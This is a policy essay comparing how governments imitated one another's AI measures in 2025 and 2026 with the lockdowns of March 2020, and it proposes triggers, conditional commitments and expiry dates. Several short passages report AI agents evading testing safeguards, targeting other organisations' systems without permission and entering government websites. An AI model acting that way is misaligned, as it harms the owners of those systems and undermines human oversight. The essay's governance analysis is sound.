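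Regulators came closer to copying one another in January 2026, when people were using Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia blocked it the next day, and the Philippines followed within the week. Neighbouring countries had closed their schools in similarly quick succession in March 2020. But the Grok scandal was worldwide, and Malaysia's regulator had already sent Musk's companies formal notices that month, so it might have blocked Grok anyway. All three countries had restored access by early February.

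### Restrictions on DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful free model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its app was the most downloaded in Apple's US App Store. On 30 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek the next day, and Texas barred it from state devices. Australia's federal government followed on 4 February, and several South Korean ministries blocked the app on their computers later that week.

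Unlike Italy, most of these governments restricted only their own staff's use of the app, on security grounds, and left the public free to use it. South Korea's privacy regulator came closest to Italy's measure when it had new downloads suspended in mid-February, but existing users could keep using the app, and downloads resumed in late April.

Shared alarm explains the first weeks of bans on DeepSeek at least as well as imitation does. The app arrived everywhere at once, and its privacy policy stated that it stored users' data in China. Taiwan, Texas and Australia had already banned the Chinese-owned video app TikTok from official devices, so they had a procedure ready, much as health ministries had pandemic plans that provided for closing schools. The head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs justified the order with her department's own threat analysis and did not cite other countries'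 bans. The Czech government's ban on DeepSeek in public administration, announced in July, is harder to attribute to the January news. By then Czech officials could see that many other governments had such bans, though their own cybersecurity agency had also issued a warning.

### Institutes on the British model

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities. The United States announced an institute of the same name on 1 November, the summit's opening day. Japan launched one in February 2024, Singapore designated one in May, and Canada and South Korea opened theirs in November. France and India announced institutes at the end of January 2025.

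With AI safety institutes, governments copied the policy itself as well as the concern behind it. Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical government bodies focused on the safety of advanced AI, with no power to regulate. Three governments are unlikely to have chosen the same name and much the same design independently within four months. They had little time to learn from results, because the British institute had barely begun to publish any when Japan set up its own.

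The calendar of international meetings explains the timing of the institutes better than any single alarm could, since they were founded over 15 months. Britain and the United States announced theirs within a week of each other, around the Bletchley summit. Canada and South Korea launched theirs a few days either side of the first meeting of an international network of institutes, in San Francisco. France and India announced theirs less than two weeks before they co-chaired the next summit, in Paris. Ministers who are about to meet their peers want something to announce, and an institute like the others' is an obvious choice. This could be emulation, but some of it was open cooperation, since ten countries and the EU had agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 that such institutes should work together.

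Other governments copied the name of Britain's AI safety institute more closely than its funding. Britain had put £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. Canada budgeted 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and the American institute received about $10 million in its first year.

The word "safety" later disappeared from the names in the same order. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The network is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) shows. Dropping the word seems to have spread as easily as adopting it, in contrast to the pattern with OECD countries' lockdown rules. But the Trump administration's open dislike of talk about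 AI safety could have influenced each of these decisions separately, and a name is much easier to change than a rule.

### Reactions to models that find security flaws

In April 2026 financial regulators became alarmed about Claude Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting on 7 April, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Canadian regulators met bank executives shortly afterwards, according to documents obtained by Reuters and reported in Balu's *Canada Regulator Warns Banks About Cyber Risks of Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* (2026).

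A group convened by the Bank of England discussed Mythos on 22 April. On 29 April, Canada's banking regulator named the model in an email to banks and insurers (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). The order of events makes it plausible that Washington prompted the others, but Canadian and British banks run much the same kinds of software as American ones, so their regulators had reason to worry whatever Bessent did. In the released passages of the email, Canadian officials cited their own existing guidance, but much of the rest is blacked out and could mention the American meeting.

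Despite the American alarm, the British group concluded that the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). In those three weeks, the issue spread as a subject for meetings and letters. The Canadian regulator published a bulletin on advanced AI only in July, after Reuters had sent it questions.

By the end of August the concern had reached the ministers and central bankers of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies. Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, wrote to them that cyber risk from advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that the letter followed tests by AI companies and the British institute in which models had targeted other organisations' systems without permission.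 Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, and the G20 set up the Board to watch for risks that cross borders, so one official could carry a concern from a national regulator to an international one.

Governments took a much more drastic step in October, when agencies in several countries shut their websites as a precaution against two serious flaws in PHP, according to The Korea Times' *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026). PHP is a programming language that by one estimate runs about 70% of the world's websites, and an attacker could use the flaws to take over a server without a password. The security company Calif had found them in August with the help of an OpenAI model. Volunteers who maintain the language released a fix on 21 October, but details had leaked the day before.

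Deccan Chronicle's *Govt Websites Go Dark After AI-Discovered Flaw Sparks Security Scramble* (2026) reports that the Dutch, French, Danish and Finnish governments took sites offline. Cybersecurity agencies in Europe and Asia urged website owners to update or go offline at once, and the US National Security Agency gave similar advice. In *Critical security issue affecting PHP*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to prepare for immediate updates.

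Of the AI cases, these shutdowns most closely resemble the timing of March 2020, but they are also the easiest to explain without imitation. The governments ran the same faulty software, and hackers were already attacking it. A Danish official who had never heard of the Dutch shutdown would have had the same reason to take a server offline. Some officials may have taken another country's shutdown as a sign that the leak was serious, or followed the advice of an agency they trusted, but the dates cannot show whether they did. The shutdowns were also a response to a flaw in a programming language, and they placed no limit on the AI models that can find such flaws.

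### From a text message to the Paris Call

A joint statement is cooperation rather than diffusion, but leaders may still join one because others have. In September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, texted his Canadian counterpart, Mark Carney, about a plan for international controls on AI. Støre said that Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson of The Wall Street Journal, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*). Ten minutes is too short to study a proposal, but Carney was already discussing AI regulation with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, around that time, so he had probably made up his mind beforehand.

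The leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission signed the resulting appeal on 21 September. They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. By their own account, they acted out of shared alarm. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A 21st country had joined by the next day, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

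The United States stayed out, Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. Støre said this was because President Donald Trump cared only about beating China. At a June summit of the G7, a group of rich democracies, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI. But the G7 leaders agreed to nothing binding, Constantin (2026) found in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

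On 29 September Trump instead signed a "morally binding" commitment with the heads of the largest AI companies. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. Three days earlier OpenAI had confirmed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the financial markets regulator. The American government had as much reason for alarm as anyone but still declined to follow. We would expect this from economic competition, because a country with leading AI companies gives something up by restricting them if its rival does not.

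On 9 November six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A day later, the Dutch government's list added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted the Japanese firm Sakana AI, bringing the totals to nine governments and nine companies.

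The signatories promised a common framework for testing advanced models, a public repository of non-sensitive findings, and early warning of serious incidents. Developers agreed to keep the ability to shut down their models, including during training. They agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The French group CeSIA complained that the text was too weak, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, found no deadlines or common limits on risk in it.

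Of all these cases, the Paris Call has the clearest record of what it drew on. In the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), the signatories name the efforts they are building on, including company commitments made at the Seoul summit, a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September and the September appeal. But the call came mostly from governments that had already signed that appeal, with France the only exception among the original six. Of the 20 countries that had signed on 21 September, 15 were missing from the Dutch list of 10 November. Some may not have been at the Paris meeting, and the declaration remained open to others.

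### The UN Secretary-General's appeal

On 23 November, at the end of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing the risks of AI, with credible and independent oversight. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

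Guterres called for countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so that they can learn from one another (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that a new UN scientific panel gives every country the same evidence to work from (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Governments in an information cascade lack this kind of shared evidence.

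His appeal has no more legal force than the WHO's pandemic declaration had. After that declaration, a government could close its schools the next morning without asking anyone, but a global framework needs the consent of other governments, including those of the United States and China. That makes a rush like the one in March 2020 very unlikely.

### What researchers have measured

Research on the spread of AI policy mostly compares documents, which shows little about who influenced whom. Gleb Papyshev and Masaru Yarime analysed the national AI strategies of 31 governments, first by reading and classifying them and then with topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They found the same three themes in every strategy: developing AI, controlling it and promoting private companies' work on it. EU countries wrote most about control, East Asian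 and post-Soviet countries about state-led development, and Britain, Ireland and the United States about promotion.

Governments could have produced this pattern by copying their neighbours, or by writing similar strategies independently because their laws and economies were similar. EU members were also working from common plans. The study does not use the order in which governments published their strategies, so it cannot separate these explanations.

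Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI from governments, companies and other organisations. Most endorsed the same few principles, such as transparency and fairness. But they differed widely on what the principles meant and how to apply them, so the terms had evidently spread further than any particular rule.

No one seems to have done an event-history analysis of the app bans, institutes or declarations described here, and it would be hard to do well. Sebhatu and colleagues had 138 adoptions in OECD countries to study, but only about ten governments founded an institute, and the timing largely followed the summit calendar.

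### Speed and cost compared with March 2020

| Measure | How fast others followed | Cost to a government that copies it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing every school, 2020 | 86 more countries in a week | Lost learning, and parents unable to work |
| Taking websites offline, 2026 | A day or two | Some online services, until the software is fixed |
| Signing a declaration on AI, 2026 | Days | Almost nothing, as no one can enforce it |
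| Barring DeepSeek from official devices, 2025 | Several governments in about a week | Almost nothing, as staff have other tools |
| Warning banks about Mythos, 2026 | About three weeks | Officials' time |
| Blocking a chatbot for everyone | Two neighbours within a week for Grok, none in Europe for ChatGPT | Users lose a tool, and the company may resist |
| Founding an institute, from 2023 | Months to more than a year | Millions a year, and scarce experts |

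Low cost helps explain which AI measures spread. Banning an AI app from official devices takes only an order to staff, and a government can quickly reverse it. An AI safety institute costs far more, and governments took far longer to copy the idea, though even Canada's budget for one is tiny compared with the cost of closing a country's schools for a week.

Rules for AI companies can also become easier to copy once another government has imposed them. In December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a law on the most advanced AI models and said it built on the one California had adopted in September. New York's legislature had passed a bill in June, but the final version was much closer to California's law. Companies that already had to comply in California had less to fear from a similar law in New York.

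Lockdowns were ruinously expensive, yet governments adopted them within days, so cost alone cannot explain why AI measures have spread less. In March 2020 people were dying in Lombardy, and a government that closed its schools could hope to protect its own population whether or not other governments did the same. Few of the countries that signed the September appeal are home to a leading AI developer. The signatories can keep a model off their own markets, but they cannot stop a company in California from training it.

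## What peer-driven action implies for responding to AI warning signs

In March 2020 most governments took drastic measures within about a fortnight, and no treaty required them to. That record supports a hopeful argument about AI, which has four premises:

1. Governments facing an unfamiliar threat follow their peers.
2. An AI warning sign would be such a threat.
3. Some respected government would move first.
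4. Following it would not cost the others too much.

If all four premises are true, one government's visible first move could start a broad response without a treaty. The fourth is the weakest, because a country that restricts AI may give its rivals an advantage, while a country that locks down protects its own people whatever others do.

### The lessons people have drawn from the pandemic

Writers on AI often call a warning sign a "warning shot", and some stretch the term to cover disasters that kill many people. Most who compare AI with COVID-19 are pessimists. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that governments may accept binding rules on AI only after a crisis, much as they agreed treaties on nuclear safety after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. But it calls COVID-19 a cautionary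 tale, in which countries disputed where the virus came from, expertise became a political issue, and the WHO could not make anyone comply. The paper describes each country as improvising its own response. This is fair for the pandemic as a whole, but it leaves out March 2020, when most governments improvised nearly the same measures.

Other pessimists point to how little governments did after the pandemic. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, puts the pandemic's toll at 15 to 35 million deaths and notes how little societies have since spent on stockpiling protective equipment or monitoring wastewater. Nate Soares had already cited the response to COVID-19 as a reason to expect little from governments on AI in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022). Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky say in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of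 the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that they would not be surprised if people did very little in response to a clear warning, or responded in a way that backfired.

*Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, another forum post, rejects this reasoning and predicts that governments would restrict AI research if a laboratory caused a major disaster. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Soares's post adds that COVID-19 doesn't prove the situation is hopeless, since governments have acted strongly against other threats.

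The pandemic can support both optimism and pessimism about government action on AI warning signs. Governments responded quickly once the virus was killing people in Europe, but they were slow to prevent harm before then and slow to prepare for the next outbreak. Acting on an AI warning sign is prevention, because the sign comes before severe harm, so the closest match in 2020 is the month between the closure of Wuhan and the outbreak in Lombardy. The WHO gave governments a clear expert warning in that month by formally declaring an international emergency on 30 January, but few did more than restrict travel. The rush to lock down in mid-March is a better guide to what governments would do after an AI disaster had begun.

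Victoria Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, wrote during the first wave that the lessons governments had learned from SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, did not carry over well to a virus that people could pass on without symptoms. She thought advanced AI might likewise differ from the weaker systems whose failures people had learned from. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

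### Whether governments would take fright and follow

Governments probably did influence one another in 2020, but nobody knows by how much, because a shared alarm would have produced much the same lockdown dates. The two explanations call for different preparations for AI, even if, as a defender of the first premise could argue, a frightening enough incident would also alarm many governments at once. Campaigners should persuade one government to go first if governments follow one another, but if they follow the news, it is more useful to publish evidence of a dangerous incident quickly and make it hard to dispute. There is a case for doing both, because the German and British participants in the ministers' call of 11 March had seen the same news as everyone else and still said that their neighbours' closures put them under pressure.

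The second premise is that officials would recognise an AI warning sign as a threat. That may be harder than it was in March 2020, when they could count the dead and the virus was the same everywhere. *When have warning shots led to international …*, an essay in the newsletter The Option Space, contrasts the fallout from Chernobyl, which scientists could trace to a Soviet reactor, with an AI failure that might be due to the model, the company using it or an attacker. People also get used to warnings. According to *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, industrial accidents usually follow a string of smaller failures that staff dismissed because nothing terrible happened immediately.

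Something like this may already be happening with AI. In *Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights*, Michael Parekh (2026) wrote in late September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of AI agents doing things nobody asked for. He found governments mostly "debating, drafting and waiting".

Even a deadly warning may not persuade people who start out doubtful. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study finding that sceptics would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. That evidence would multiply the odds by about 2.5, but the sceptics start so low that the change barely matters. The same evidence would take someone who began at 10% to about 22%. A warning sign is therefore most likely to move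 governments that were already worried.

*Warning shots a theory* argues that politicians might act on AI without a disaster because AI threatens their own lives and power, as nuclear weapons did. The 20 governments that signed September's appeal for controls on AI cited recent incidents, so warnings have had some effect.

The closest historical match may be the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time and released very little radiation. The Option Space essay counts it as a failure of international cooperation because no treaty followed. But regulators in other countries changed how they trained operators and planned for emergencies. This supports a modest version of the hopeful argument, that governments learn from a foreign warning and adopt cheap reforms without any agreement.

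The third premise is that a respected government would go first. Italy locked down because its hospitals were filling up, whereas an AI warning sign might let every government wait. Governments without a leading AI developer have the least to lose from restricting AI, but their restrictions also do the least to make it safer. Still, a government that made a developer suspend a dangerous model without driving the company abroad would show others that this was possible, just as Italy showed British advisers that a democracy could lock down.

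A company could also go first. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling in September for AI companies to slow down. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate history* imagines the company stopping work unilaterally and other countries responding. One commenter reasonably found it jarring that everything went well even though the fictional Anthropic published no evidence for its decision. Other governments can learn from a costly decision if they believe the company knows something, but they would learn far more if it published its evidence.

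### The cost of acting before rivals

Suppose that restricting AI is worth 2 to a state, in whatever units it uses to compare safety with wealth and power. If no rival does the same, the state loses 5 in competitive position. The loss shrinks in proportion as more rivals act, so when a share *p* of them have acted, the state's net gain is

2 − 5 × (1 − p).

| Rivals that have acted | Value of acting | Competitive loss | Net gain |
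|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| 20% | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| 40% | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 60% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100% | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The state acts only once 60% of its rivals have. If every state is in this position, none will act first, even though each would gain 2 if they all acted. A lockdown can be expensive too, but its benefits at home are large even if nobody else locks down. If those benefits are worth 6 and the competitive loss is still 5, a government gains 1 by acting alone. Unlike a government that locked down first in March 2020, one that acts first on AI may be worse off unless others follow.

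States differ in how many rivals must act before they do, so a chain could still form. Suppose there are eleven rival states. The first will act alone, the second once one rival has acted, the third once two have, and so on, so eventually all eleven act. If the second state instead waited for two rivals, the first would act and nobody would follow, even though only one state had become slightly more cautious. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this fragility in 1978. Because of it, surveys of how willing governments are on average to act would be a poor guide to whether a first move would spread.

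The example is also optimistic, because it assumes that a state gains nothing by holding out while others restrain themselves. If it would gain 1 by holding out when all its rivals have acted, and proportionately less when fewer have, it waits until 75% of them have acted (3 / (5 − 1)). If it would gain 2, it waits for all of them, and if it would gain more than 2, it never acts. Imitation cannot make the state act in that last case, so it would need a penalty for staying out or a reward for joining in.

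*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the AI race formally and reaches an even bleaker conclusion, that a warning shot would not by itself slow the race. A disaster would hurt the leader and the follower equally, so learning that it would be worse lowers the value of both positions by the same amount and leaves each side as keen as before to be first. If each also thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, the warning gives it a reason to speed up. The result depends on the assumption that the winner takes nearly everything. Where several countries can profit from AI, coming second is a smaller loss, and a warning is more likely to change their minds.

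Countries have sometimes held back from technologies that looked too useful to resist. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds surprisingly varied examples and suggests that people underestimate how often this happens, because technologies that were never deployed are hard to study. The costs of restraint can also fall. The chemical company DuPont stopped opposing limits on ozone-depleting gases once it had profitable substitutes, which helped make the 1987 Montreal Protocol possible. And many restrictions on AI would disrupt daily life far less than a lockdown. A limit on training the most powerful models would directly affect a handful of companies, whereas a school closure affects every family with children.

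### How far Washington and Beijing decide the outcome

Counting rivals is misleading when two matter far more than the rest. Wilkinson and colleagues cite private AI investment of $110 billion in the United States and expected investment of $98 billion in China in 2025. The figures measure different things, but together the two countries outspend everyone else.

Suppose a third country attributes 45% of the competition it faces to the United States, 35% to China and 20% to all other countries. If all the others restrict AI but the United States and China do not, only 20% of the competition disappears, and the third country still loses 2 by joining. If the United States also joins, 65% disappears and the third country gains slightly. If China joins instead, 55% disappears, which is just short of the threshold. A coalition of twenty or even a hundred governments could therefore still fall short.

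The United States and China are each other's main rival. With the same payoffs, each would act only if it thought the other more than 60% likely to do so. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, argues that China's leaders have to be properly frightened too. Fear might make each side value acting more, but neither would know what the other was doing. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that China would let outsiders inspect its models closely enough to check, and see little reason for Washington to bind its own companies by treaty. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) objects that even if others could detect a violation, they could not enforce a pause on a large and powerful state.

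In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents, although Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. According to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their November meeting that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

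These agreements cover measures that require little sacrifice, where the worked example predicts progress. An incident channel reveals little that a rival could use, and it could help each side judge whether the other is alarmed. Neither government has agreed to limit what its companies build.

Smaller countries still have some influence. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that they can host negotiations and that some control essential parts of the AI supply chain. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips. But withholding these machines is coercion, and the affected countries may retaliate instead of following the example.

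### Measures drafted in advance

If governments copy the policies available to them, it matters which policies are available when warning signs appear. National pandemic plans covered school closures but not border closures, and both spread quickly in 2020, so a measure can spread without a plan drafted in advance. Such a plan probably matters more for AI, because any government knows how to close a border, but few know how to suspend an AI model.

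Two older cases suggest that others can adopt a draft years after it is written. After Three Mile Island, American nuclear companies founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Operators worldwide copied it after the Chernobyl accident seven years later. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, American officials had a complete plan for phasing down HFCs, a family of greenhouse gases used in refrigeration, years before other countries were ready to agree to one in 2016.

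For AI, a model law might let a regulator suspend a named system until an independent tester had examined it. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend fixing the core of such a text in advance and letting governments choose among the other parts to suit the crisis. The experience of India and South Africa supports leaving that choice to governments, since a general stay-at-home order suited them much less than it suited rich countries. The events of 2020 therefore give some support to preparing a template, but the idea that one would spread a burdensome AI measure rests on analogy. In the worked example, a draft that reduced a state's preparation burden by 0.5 would lower its threshold from 60% to 50%, but would not reduce the competitive loss.

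### Triggers and commitments that take effect together

A trigger is an event that governments agree beforehand will require action, so they do not have to argue about its importance while it is happening. The WHO's declaration of an emergency on 30 January 2020 was such a trigger, and it may have achieved little because it came with no list of closures to adopt. A trigger for AI should therefore come with a list of specific actions, though a single case is weak evidence for this rule.

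It is hard to decide which AI incidents should count as warning signs. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests its proposed thresholds on ten incidents. The criteria would escalate a Russian campaign that used AI to mass-produce fake news, but not Israel's reported use of AI to identify military targets, because the scheme excludes military uses. Governments might refuse to sign anything broader, but the scheme therefore misses some of the most dangerous uses of AI.

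Officials also have to hear about an incident before they can act on it. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering them, and that the agency coordinate any containment. Such reporting would not have been enough in the Russian case, which came to light through intelligence work, journalism and outside audits of the media.

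Conditional commitments address the competitive loss. Each state passes a law restricting AI that takes effect only once rivals accounting for, say, 60% of the competition have passed similar laws. No state then has to go first, and no treaty is necessary if the laws match. The precedents are mixed. The Paris Agreement of 2015 needed 55 countries responsible for 55% of emissions to join before it took effect, and it met that condition in less than a year. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, including the United States and China, and has never taken effect. If the threshold is too low, a commitment can begin without the countries that matter most, but raising it enough to include them all lets any one of them block it.

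The 2020 evidence doesn't test conditional commitments, because governments locked down without them. The case for them rests only on the arithmetic and on other treaties.

### A body that governments trust

The response to the WHO's pandemic declaration is some evidence that a respected authority can speed up action. But governments ignored the WHO's advice against travel bans, so such a body may be better at encouraging frightened governments to act than at restraining them.

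When the WannaCry malware spread through the computers of Britain's National Health Service in 2017, some hospital organisations shut down their own systems because they had heard nothing from central authorities, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, who want governments to give the national AI institutes formal duties in a crisis. But governments launched the institutes' international network without China. By contrast, the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency when the Chernobyl accident happened, and both sides in the Cold War trusted the agency's experts, which partly explains how the agency could help countries agree two treaties within five months.

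An AI body would also need to know what would convince its audience. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists these as open questions: which warnings would matter to which decision-makers, and what emergency plans the American government and AI companies need. Without answers, a trusted body could issue a warning and still be unable to say what to do.

### Separate assessments of the same warning

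A body that everyone follows can also lead everyone into the same mistake. The historian Ferguson treats the sudden agreement in September 2026 that AI should slow down as a bad sign in itself. He has a point if people agreed because others had, since later decisions in an information cascade add no evidence. But their agreement would be reassuring if they had each come to that view by looking at the incidents themselves.

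Suppose five national institutes assess whether a model is dangerous, and each is right 70% of the time. If they work independently, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If they all rely on one company's test results and share its errors, the majority will be right only 70% of the time, no better than a single institute. Much of the world is closer to the second case. Wilkinson and colleagues note that most regulators lack the computing power to test advanced models and depend on what developers tell them.

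Institutes could divide the work so that at least some run their own tests and publish their evidence before seeing one another's conclusions. Governments may not have time to wait for this in an emergency, but they could impose a short, reversible restriction while the institutes complete their separate assessments.

In 2020, countries with weaker institutions followed their neighbours more closely. This is indirect evidence for the value of independent assessments, but no study has shown that such assessments led governments to better decisions on lockdowns, so the main support is theoretical.

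### Expiry dates and reviews

The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* draws the opposite lesson from COVID-19 to most writers on AI. It warns that fear of AI, like fear of the virus, could justify permanent emergency rule, with central control over computing, research and information. The institute is a prominent critic of lockdowns, but its worry has some support in the finding that OECD governments followed their neighbours in tightening restrictions and not detectably in loosening them. If governments did the same with AI restrictions, they would need a reason other than their neighbours' example to lift them. An expiry date would provide one, because ministers would have to justify renewing the restriction.

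Expiry dates can also make it less risky to go first. Suppose the gains and losses in the worked example are yearly, and the state restricts AI alone for three months, losing 0.75. If its rivals then follow, it gains 2 over the next year. If they do not and the restriction expires, it loses nothing more, so going first is worthwhile when the chance that they will follow is above 37.5%. If the restriction instead stays in force for the full fifteen months, the state loses 3.75 if its rivals do not follow, and the chance that they will has to be above 75%.

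If rivals know that a restriction will lapse in three months, some will wait for it to lapse rather than join. They would have less reason to wait if the restriction continued automatically once enough rivals had joined.

Reviews can become a formality as well. Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 had a two-year limit and required a House of Commons vote every six months, and members renewed its temporary powers each time. An AI restriction could also expire on schedule while models are becoming more capable. Reviewers could guard against both problems by checking whether the model has passed specified tests. The restriction would end early if it has, and would need a new vote to continue if it has not.
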